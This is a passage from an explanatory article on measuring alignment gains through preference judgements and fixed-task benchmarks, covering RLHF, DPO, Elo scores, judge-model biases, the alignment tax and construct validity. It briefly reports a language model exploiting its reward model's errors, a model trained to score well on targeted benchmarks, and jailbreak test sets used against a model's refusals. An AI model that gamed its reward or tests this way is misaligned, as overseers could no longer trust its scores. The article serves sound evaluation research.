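# Measuring alignment gains with human preference judgements and fixed-task benchmarks

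## Preference judgements, fixed tasks and the claim of better alignment

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a system that can continue almost any passage but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore add alignment training, which is meant to make the model behave as people intend. To show that it worked, they usually offer two kinds of evidence. In a preference judgement, a person (or another model used in place of one) chooses the better of two answers without a fixed correct answer to go by. A fixed-task benchmark is a set of tasks that anyone can score against known answers or set rules. Developers often conclude that one model is "better aligned" than another from the results of a mixed suite, which contains both kinds of evaluation. How well the results support that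 conclusion depends on how each score is produced and what "aligned" means.

### Alignment training

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a sample of prompts, and the model learns to imitate the answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts this way as the first step in making InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model.

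Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the fine-tuned model. Raters rank several of the model's answers to one prompt (between four and nine in the InstructGPT work), and the developers use the rankings to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. They fit it so that the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that a rater will prefer one to the other. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards answers with high rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, so without the penalty the language model could drift into text that earns a high reward but that no rater would choose.

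Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: for any given reward, the best model under the drift penalty is the starting model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the probabilities of the two models:

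reward = β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The prompt term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so a developer can train the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.

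RLHF and DPO both train a model to give the answers that human raters are predicted to prefer. If similar raters then compare the trained model with its predecessor on similar prompts, a high win rate is evidence that the optimisation succeeded, but not that raters' preferences were the right thing to optimise.

### From single choices to a score

A preference evaluation starts with a sample of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took theirs from customers whose prompts were not used in training. The model under test and a comparison model each answer every prompt, and a rater picks the answer they prefer without knowing which model wrote it. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its answer.

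*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website that runs the same procedure with volunteers. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation until one model seems better, then votes for a winner, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. The operators filter out conversations that contain a model or company name. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

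With many models, a plain average of win rates misleads, since it takes no account of how strong each model's opponents were, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out. Chatbot Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model one strength score and derives every win probability from the gap between two scores. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

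Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. The gap a − b is the log-odds that A beats B, so a win rate of 70% corresponds to odds of 0.7 to 0.3 and a gap of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. Many leaderboards report the gap on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points, so a 70% win rate is a lead of about 147 points. The model also predicts results for pairs that were never compared. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C about 84% of the time. Real raters' preferences may not follow this pattern, and a single strength score cannot represent them when they don't.

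Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between scores are meaningful. Those gaps depend on the opponents, prompts and raters used. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found smaller Elo gaps between models than an earlier Anthropic study had found between comparable models. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models sampled words, but thought that a different pool of raters, or raters who had grown used to better answers, might also have contributed. Raters also disagree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues' trained raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63%.

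Because human raters are slow and expensive, developers often use a judge model, a language model that gives preference judgements in their place. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe judges that compare two answers, grade a single answer on a scale, or grade with the help of a reference solution. Since a judge's verdict may depend on which answer comes first, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. On MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, and the experts agreed with one another in 81%. These figures exclude ties. With ties included, they fall to 66% and 63% on the first turn.

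So GPT-4 was about as good a substitute for one rater as another rater would have been. But the agreement depended on how unequal the two models were, rising from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer who compares two successive versions of a model is usually looking at a closely matched pair. The order of the answers remained a problem with a later judge. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had GPT-4o compare various models' answers with a baseline's. Its verdict changed with the order in 58.3% of cases on one widely used set of prompts and 50.7% on another, and they discarded those cases before using the verdicts to test other models as judges. Experiments have separately measured further biases in both human raters and judge models.

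### From answers to an accuracy

HumanEval is an example of a fixed-task benchmark. It has 164 short Python programming problems, each with a set of checks in place of an answer key. A program scores one point if it passes every check and zero otherwise, and accuracy is the share of problems solved.

Accuracy on a fixed-task benchmark has a margin of error even though the scoring itself adds none. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, so the score estimates an underlying skill. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy p on n items is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). A model that solves 137 of the 164 HumanEval problems scores 83.5% with a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 78% to 89%. The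 formula also applies to a win rate without ties. A model that wins 70% of 200 independent comparisons has a 95% interval of about 64% to 76%, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 100 to 200 Elo points.

Two adjustments to the standard error matter when comparing scores before and after training. Items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and grouped items provide less information than the same number of independent items. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. Comparing two models item by item can reduce the standard error, because models tend to get the same items wrong and the comparison removes that shared variation. If two scores each have a standard error of 3 points and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference falls from 4.2 points to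 3.

Fixed-task benchmarks are objective in their scoring, since two people who apply the same rule to the same answer will give it the same mark, but testers still choose the tasks and how to put the questions. Ouyang and colleagues reported that classification and question answering, which fill many public test sets because they are easy to score automatically, made up about 18% of their customers' use of the models, against about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its results with those of HELM, an older evaluation project, for three models that both had tested. The results matched well on ten benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation). The correlation was only 0.25 on four others, where the model had to write out an answer that exactly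 matched a label, probably because HELM had put worked examples in the prompt and Desai and colleagues had not. Three models are very few for a rank correlation, but both projects used the same items and answer keys.

### Preferred, higher-scoring, better aligned

The claim that a model is better aligned is broader than the claim that raters prefer it or that it scores higher. Raters' preferences are the choices of certain people or judge models on certain prompts, and benchmark scores measure performance on certain items. "Better aligned" describes how the model behaves across all its uses, including those that no rater or answer key covered.

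Research papers often treat better preference scores as better alignment without comment. In *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim "superior alignment performance" for a new training method based on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which all use a judge model to rate answers. Liu and colleagues are more explicit that by "alignment" they mean a general ability to follow instructions and give helpful, high-quality responses. If alignment means that, a model that wins more comparisons is better aligned almost by definition, but the claim is then much weaker than most readers would suppose.

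Zheng and colleagues (2023) show how much preference and accuracy results can differ. LLaMA was Meta's family of models without alignment training, and Vicuna was LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations between users and a chatbot. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Model | MMLU, % correct | MT-Bench, GPT-4's grade out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, about 3,000 selected conversations | 37.3 | 5.95 |
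| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 2.61 |

Training the small model on a few thousand conversations more than doubled its grade from GPT-4, the judge, but barely changed its MMLU score. Training on the full set of conversations added another ten points on MMLU and almost nothing to the grade. The larger model, without this training, matched the fully trained small one on MMLU, yet GPT-4 gave it less than half the grade. Zheng and colleagues concluded that developers should use both kinds of test. That is sound advice about coverage, but using both does not amount to testing alignment. As they acknowledged, their study concentrated on helpfulness and largely neglected safety.

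### What "aligned" is supposed to mean

The usual definition of an aligned AI, as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest assistant gives accurate information, expresses confidence that matches how often it is right, and is candid about its own abilities. A harmless assistant avoids offensive and discriminatory output, refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care with consequential advice. These criteria can conflict, most clearly when a user wants help with something harmful. Askell and colleagues describe them as "at least somewhat subjective" and leave whoever deploys the system responsible for the exact definition.

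Ouyang and colleagues adopted the definition, but had to decide how to measure each part of it. They used raters' preferences as their main measure of helpfulness. Strictly measuring honesty would require comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. Because nobody could read a model's beliefs directly, they measured truthfulness instead. For harmlessness, they first had raters mark answers as potentially harmful, but this required too much guessing about how people would use the output, so they switched to narrower signs such as violent content. They also told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the two sets of preference judgements reflect different priorities.

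Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They asked the crowdworkers to reward honest answers but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, and in those cases they preferred the less honest answer.

A deeper objection is that preferences may be the wrong target. The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes between following a person's instructions, following their intentions, and following their preferences or values. These can differ even for a single user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the preferences people reveal by their choices may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by circumstances they have had to accept). For example, someone may click on a link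 without benefiting from it or valuing what it leads to. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that a preference mixes a person's values with other influences, which can't be told apart from the preference alone.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) criticise the whole "preferentist" approach, which treats preferences as the basis of alignment. They see preferences as at best a proxy for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists three assumptions behind RLHF and DPO: that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that training on preference data is a sound way to make AI safe.

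A developer can accept much of this objection and still collect preference data. Raters who have time, expertise and clear instructions give better evidence about values than clicks do. Askell and colleagues left open whether preferences, idealised preferences, wellbeing or ethical rankings should count, and whose. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. The objection applies to inferring that a model is better aligned because raters preferred it. A win rate alone does not justify that inference, which also requires an argument that these raters, judging these prompts under these instructions, could recognise the behaviour in question.

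### Construct validity

Social scientists have long faced the same difficulty with qualities such as intelligence. They use the term "construct" for a quality that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the abilities of language models. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is said to measure. Two tests of it date from the 1950s. Different measures of the same quality should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different qualities should give different results (discriminant validity).

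Suppose a developer claims that training has made a model more honest. Across a range of models, those that score higher on a truthfulness test should then also be rated more honest and invent fewer facts in summaries. These three measures should also correlate more strongly with one another than with, say, mathematics scores. If they don't, they may reflect general ability rather than honesty.

Desai and colleagues ran tests of this kind on 53 models and 56 benchmarks, of which they kept 48 for the main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by the quality each was meant to measure and correlated the resulting rankings of models. Benchmarks of reasoning and of knowledge correlated as strongly across the two groups as within them, so they did not distinguish the two qualities. Among safety benchmarks, correlations within the groups for bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe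 content were often near zero or negative. The tests may still be sound because, as Desai and colleagues point out, "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviours. But a better score on one bias test is weak grounds for expecting a better score on another.

One of these tests, BBQ, may not measure bias when testers report only its accuracy. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced about men or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model. Tests of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, were more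 informative. They showed that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which scores for refusing harmful requests would not have shown on their own.

Two measures can also agree merely because they share a method. Desai and colleagues examined what best predicted how closely two benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension or refusal would correlate. Whether a judge model scored both was a strong predictor. Once they accounted for that, whether the two were meant to measure the same quality made no detectable difference. A second judge-scored result therefore confirms the first less than the number of tests suggests, and agreement between a judge model's verdicts and a test scored by fixed rules is stronger evidence.

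## The same model before and after alignment training

No design gives more direct evidence of what alignment training does than comparing the same model before and after it. Both versions have the same architecture and pretraining data, so if the tests stay the same, a difference between their scores must come from alignment training or from chance. A gap between the scores of two companies' models can have many other causes, because the models also differ in size, pretraining data and much else.

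Comparing a model before and after alignment training measures the effect of the training as a whole, so a developer who changes the method and adds new data at the same time can't tell which of them helped. The size of the difference also depends on whether "before" means the raw pretrained model, the same model with a helpful prompt, or a version that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training is partly random, so two runs from the same starting point can produce different results.

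### InstructGPT

With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set the pattern for later work. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). About 40 contractors wrote the example answers, ranked outputs for the reward model and did the main evaluation. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, selected by OpenAI partly for their ability to spot sensitive content. The prompts came mainly from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models in OpenAI's web interface, and more than 96% were in English.

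Raters preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 in 85% (± 3 points) of comparisons. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of good answers, the figure fell to 71%. These rates correspond to Elo leads of about 301 and 156 points, so if the Bradley–Terry model holds here, a good prompt alone closed nearly half the gap. The 85% figure therefore depends considerably on using the unprompted model as "before". Training still improved the results much more than size did, since raters preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger.

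To test whether the model had merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it, Ouyang and colleagues hired other raters, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for models of that kind, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these versions in 78% and 79% of comparisons, so fine-tuning on standard tasks was a poor substitute for training on preferences, at least on these customers' prompts.

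The other results were more mixed. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, raters found made-up content in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues say in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In their detailed results, they call the improvements "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

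When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. So the training seems to have made the model better at following instructions, and less toxic only as a result. This fits the guidelines for the training data, which put helpfulness to the user first. The SFT model was the least toxic on these prompts, but raters liked its answers least, possibly because many were very short or broken.

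InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, which compare the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences. An unbiased model should give both sentences the same probability. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT scored as more biased, but it also seemed to favor one sentence more strongly whether or not that sentence matched a stereotype. The training may therefore have changed the bias score without changing how prejudiced the model was.

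### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues also found that plain RLHF made the model worse at several fixed tasks. Scores fell on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday description (HellaSwag), and translation from French to English. They called such a loss an alignment tax, and worried that a high tax would tempt people to use models that were more capable but had no alignment training.

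Their remedy was to keep some pretraining going during RLHF. The full objective was

reward − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the SFT model) + γ × log(probability of pretraining text)

The first two terms are ordinary RLHF, with β setting the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The last term rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well, and γ sets its weight. With this term, the drops in benchmark scores shrank on every dataset and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still scored lower on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising β instead reduced the reward much more and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores.

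Raters' preferences hardly changed when the researchers added the pretraining term, even though it recovered most of the model's large losses in reading comprehension and translation. A developer who had collected only preference judgements would not have noticed those losses.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the effect of RLHF on benchmark scores depended on model size. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on general knowledge, common sense, story completion and trivia. After RLHF, small models did markedly worse. The 13B and 52B models improved on everything except trivia when the prompt had no worked examples, and scored about the same as before when examples were included. Similarly, when models already fine-tuned on Python code received RLHF on ordinary conversations, the small models' scores on the HumanEval programming benchmark fell and the large models' scores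 rose.

Bai and colleagues warned that studies of small models alone could therefore mislead. They also noted a possible confound. Their crowdworkers had produced the preference data by talking to 52B models, so the data may have suited large models better. Their tests of gender bias exposed a weakness in the before-and-after design, since training can change how a model responds to a test as well as the quality the test is meant to measure. After RLHF, a model was less than a tenth as likely to complete a phrase like "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. The test compares the probabilities of those words, so its result for the trained model would have been mostly noise.

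Developers can learn more by asking raters narrower questions than from a win rate alone, which combines different aspects of a model's behaviour in one number. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, a paper on DeepMind's Sparrow, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) split good conduct into separate rules and asked raters about each rule as well as about their overall preference. Raters preferred Sparrow to the baseline models. When raters deliberately tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. For factual questions, the evidence Sparrow cited supported its answer 78% of the time. The researchers also found that following the rules did not stop Sparrow from treating social groups unevenly.

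Changes in benchmark scores also depend on how far the training goes. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) followed OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, through training. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores fell steadily, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. The baseline was the SFT model, so these losses were in addition to any changes SFT had already caused.

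Lin and colleagues take a higher reward to mean better alignment with human preferences. An earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues had suggested that this assumption is only partly safe. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a language model against one and scored it with the other. The two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the language model was exploiting that reward model's particular errors. Late in training, then, a model may be losing more and more benchmark performance while gaining reward that raters would not recognise as improvement.

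The alignment tax can be reduced, however. Lin and colleagues found that averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between reward and lost skills than nearly any other remedy they tried, including stopping early and penalising large changes in the weights. They then averaged different layers in different proportions. For Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this raised the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. That test has 805 prompts, so the change in win rate could be chance, but there was no sign that the model lost preference as it recovered some skill.

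### SOS-Bench's two-stage comparison

The InstructGPT results compare preference and benchmark scores for a single training procedure. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for three versions of Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, each trained with SFT on a different dataset and then with DPO on the same set of preferences, UltraFeedback. The researchers tested the models before and after DPO on Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a judge model compares answers to 500 prompts with those of an early GPT-4, and on SOS-Bench, their own collection of 19 fixed-task benchmarks.

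| SFT dataset | Judge-model score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 (+8.1) | 25.5 → 24.5 (−1.0) | 43.8 → 44.5 (+0.7) | 50.6 → 51.0 (+0.4) |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 (+22.8) | 23.6 → 21.8 (−1.8) | 36.6 → 38.5 (+1.9) | 43.9 → 48.9 (+5.0) |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 (+4.6) | 23.2 → 21.4 (−1.8) | 41.4 → 39.4 (−2.0) | 47.9 → 48.5 (+0.6) |

DPO raised the judge-model score for all three models, more than doubling it for two, but world knowledge fell in all three. Instruction following rose in two models and fell in one, each time by less than its margin of error, and only the Magpie model became clearly safer. The UltraChat row is less certain than it looks, because Feuer and colleagues report different figures for what appears to be the same pair of models in a separate comparison of training methods. There, safety falls from 47.9 to 46.8,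 and the judge-model score starts at 4.4 instead of 9.2.

Feuer and colleagues propose that one model is better aligned than another if it does better on all three benchmark groups. By this rule, DPO did not make any of the three models better aligned, since all of them lost world knowledge. But the rule depends on equating instruction following with helpfulness, safety with harmlessness and world knowledge with honesty, the three parts of the "helpful, honest, harmless" definition of alignment.

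Feuer and colleagues define a model as more honest if and only if it scores higher on world knowledge, which is hard to defend. They argue that a model can't tell the truth unless it knows what the truth is, but this only makes knowledge a condition of being reliably accurate. Suppose two models know the same facts, but one admits when it doesn't know an answer and the other bluffs. Askell and colleagues' definition of honesty, which includes candour about one's own abilities, counts the first as more honest. A test that counts only correct answers does not, and it may even score the second higher, because bluffing sometimes produces a right answer. Under Feuer and colleagues' definition, a very knowledgeable model could also deceive people and still count as more honest than a less knowledgeable one that doesn't.

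The benchmarks in the group make the label even harder to accept, because a model that gets worse at algebra has not become less honest. The group includes competition mathematics, programming, data analysis and logic puzzles, and more than half of the questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

About 45% of the items in the safety group come from BBQ, whose accuracy partly reflects reasoning, and the published margins of error are consistent with every item counting equally. The group also includes WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge on which a model scores higher the more questions it gets wrong. A model that lost some knowledge of biology could therefore score higher on safety and lower on honesty.

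None of this undermines the main result if the columns are read literally. DPO greatly increased the judge model's preference for these models' answers and slightly lowered their knowledge and reasoning scores. This pattern does not show that the models became less honest, and it covers only 8B models and one preference dataset. Feuer and colleagues tried four other training methods on the UltraChat model, and none improved all three groups of scores either. ORPO, for example, slightly raised the world knowledge and instruction following scores but lowered the safety score by 4.8 points.

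### Showing that nothing was lost

A finding of "no significant difference" in a benchmark score after training doesn't show that the skill survived, though developers often report such findings and readers tend to interpret them that way. In the instruction-following column above, the UltraChat model lost 2.0 points, and each of its two scores has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −7 to +3. The loss is not significant, but the data are compatible with a fall of seven points. The default in an ordinary significance test is no change, so a small or noisy benchmark will nearly always show "no significant difference".

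In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the change is large enough to matter, whereas in an ordinary test it is that there is no change. The researcher first chooses the smallest change that would matter, say 5 points in either direction. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), uses one test to rule out a fall of 5 points or more and another to rule out a rise of 5 points or more. At the customary 5% level, both are ruled out exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The UltraChat result fails, because its 90% interval reaches about −6.

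A significance test checks whether there is a difference at all, and an equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than a chosen margin, so a result can pass or fail both. The Tulu model's loss of 1.0 point in world knowledge is statistically significant because the score is based on more than 20,000 questions, which makes it precise. The loss is also small enough that it would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

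Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used equivalence as the main test of what DPO does to a model's skills. The study used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model already fine-tuned for work with companies' financial filings. Yuan trained it eight times from the same starting point with different random seeds, using a form of DPO that corrects for answer length and adds a reward for keeping the preferred answers likely. Yuan then measured the effect on three tasks of 160 items each. In the extraction task, the model pulled a company's stock symbol, a section and a date out of a passage. In the tool-call task, it wrote a structured request to a search tool, and in the routing task, it assigned a query to one of five fixed categories.

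| Task | Before, % correct | After, % correct | Change | 90% interval across runs | 90% interval across items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| Tool call | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

A task counted as preserved only if it passed on both intervals and at least seven of the eight runs stayed within 5 points of the starting score. Extraction passed. The tool-call task narrowly failed because one interval extended just beyond −5. Routing lost almost a third of its accuracy. An average over the three tasks would have hidden how differently the same training procedure affected them. The routing loss also varied from 17 to 45 points between runs, so a researcher who trained the model only once could have reported either figure.

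Partway through training, average accuracy on extraction appeared to fall to 62% when Yuan required an exact match with the answer key. The model had begun to write "1" where the key had "Item 1", and accuracy was 98.8% once the scorer accepted such variants. The model could still find the right section, although a program that needs the exact string would have failed on those outputs. In routing, however, the model sometimes invented plausible-looking categories that were not on the list, and increasingly as training went on, it chose a wrong category from the list.

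The reason routing declined most is unclear. Most of the preference data favoured long analytical answers over shortened ones, and a routing answer is a single label. Yuan suggests that tasks decline most when their format is furthest from the preferred style, but does not claim that three tasks can prove this. The model may also have had an advantage on the extraction task, because at least half of the items shared a company and section with filings used for the preference data.

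Yuan chose the 5-point margin by judgement. It amounts to 8 of the 160 items, and a stricter reader could choose a smaller margin. Yuan fixed it before the main experiment but after pilot runs with two of the eight seeds, and the verdicts are the same without those two. The training adjusted only 0.034% of one small model's parameters and used artificial preferences that were easy to tell apart. Yuan did not test safety, run a version without the added reward, or measure whether anyone preferred the trained model's answers. The study is therefore better evidence about how to test for an alignment tax than about how large the tax usually is.

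### Effects on values, safety and style

Alignment training can also change a model in ways that tests of skill don't measure. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) studied how trying to change one of a model's values affects the others. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, which include security, power, tradition and hedonism. Their dataset has 29,568 items, each describing a situation and an action that either expresses or goes against one of the values. A model rates the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention. Chen and Shen steered four models with examples in the prompt, and also trained one of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with SFT and DPO.

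The gain is how much the target value moved. The tax is based on how strongly the shifts in each pair of values correlate across situations. These correlations are combined into one number, which is high when many values move together. In one DPO run meant to make the model value power less, two late checkpoints had almost the same gain (0.105 and 0.109) but different taxes (0.134 and 0.158). A developer who looked only at the target value would have had no reason to choose one over the other.

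The idea is useful, but the measurements are harder to interpret. As published, the formula for the overall tax can't give a result below 1, because every value correlates perfectly with itself, yet all the reported results lie between 0.09 and 0.16. If Chen and Shen left out those self-correlations, the results correspond to a typical correlation of only 0.03 to 0.05 between two values, which is very weak. They also write that SFT achieved a higher gain than DPO, but their figures show the reverse. "Tax" is also a loaded name, because the measure counts any joint movement, even when a model's emphasis on power falls, its emphasis on other people's welfare rises, and the developer welcomes both changes.

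A developer choosing between training methods needs a comparison that keeps the starting model and the data fixed. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, where they applied four methods to one SFT version of LLaMA-7B. Besides DPO, they tested PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, and two newer methods, KTO and ORPO. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary SFT and doesn't compare the model with its starting point. All four used the same mixture of general instructions and safety examples.

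The researchers compared the results on factual accuracy, safety, conciseness, diversity and "proactivity" (offering a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request). A larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, judged most of these on whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. Its judgements matched those of human experts in 98.4% of cases for safety and 84.8% for proactivity.

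No method was best at everything. DPO and KTO were the most factually accurate on prompts that differed from those in training. DPO was also the most proactive, but its answers were long. PPO best balanced constructive refusals with brevity. Every method except ORPO reduced diversity, by one measure of how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. A single win rate would have hidden these differences or weighed them by the judge's preference for length.

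The safety results depend heavily on the test set. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered when it should have refused. The first column uses prompts from the same source as the safety training data, and the other two use different datasets.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (same source as training) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
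| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

On the familiar prompts, ORPO looks almost as safe as PPO. On DataAdvisor, ORPO answered half of the harmful requests, while PPO answered almost none. No model in this setting refused more than about 2% of harmless requests, so the gains did not come from refusing everything.

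The SFT model in the top row was trained only on general instructions, while the other four were also trained on safety examples. The drop from 91.4% to 0.4% therefore reflects both PPO and the new data, and SFT on the same safety examples might have achieved part of it. The differences among the four methods are better evidence of their effects, because they shared a starting model and a training set.

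## Whether gains on one test carry over to others

Training can improve the behaviour a test measures without improving the quality the test is meant to represent. For example, the ORPO model refused most harmful requests from a familiar source but answered half of those in another dataset. It has also become fairly easy to improve results on a chosen test. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company's model Claude worked autonomously to train other models out of ten kinds of alignment failure. For all ten, it found changes that improved scores on the public benchmarks it was targeting without degrading the models' capabilities. It used three benchmarks for privacy violations, for instance, which is better than using one, but a benchmark used to guide training is no longer an independent check on it.

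Independent checks differ in how closely they resemble the training. Held-out items are new questions from the same test. Good scores on them show that the model has not simply memorised answers, but the items share the topic, format and scoring of the training items, so a model that has learned the habits of that test will also do well on them. A different test of the same trait changes the format and the situations, so a gain that also appears there is less likely to come from such habits. In an open-ended audit, which has no fixed list of items, an investigator (usually another model) puts the model into many different situations and a grader looks for any bad conduct. Audits can reveal failures that nobody thought to write a test for, but their results depend heavily on the grader.

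Many checks fall between these types. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Half came from an attacker model that had produced no training data, so these were new in origin as well as wording, but they had the same aim as the attacks used in training. A harder test used attackers that differed considerably from those used in training and adapted to the model's replies over several turns.

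### Li's comparison of training methods

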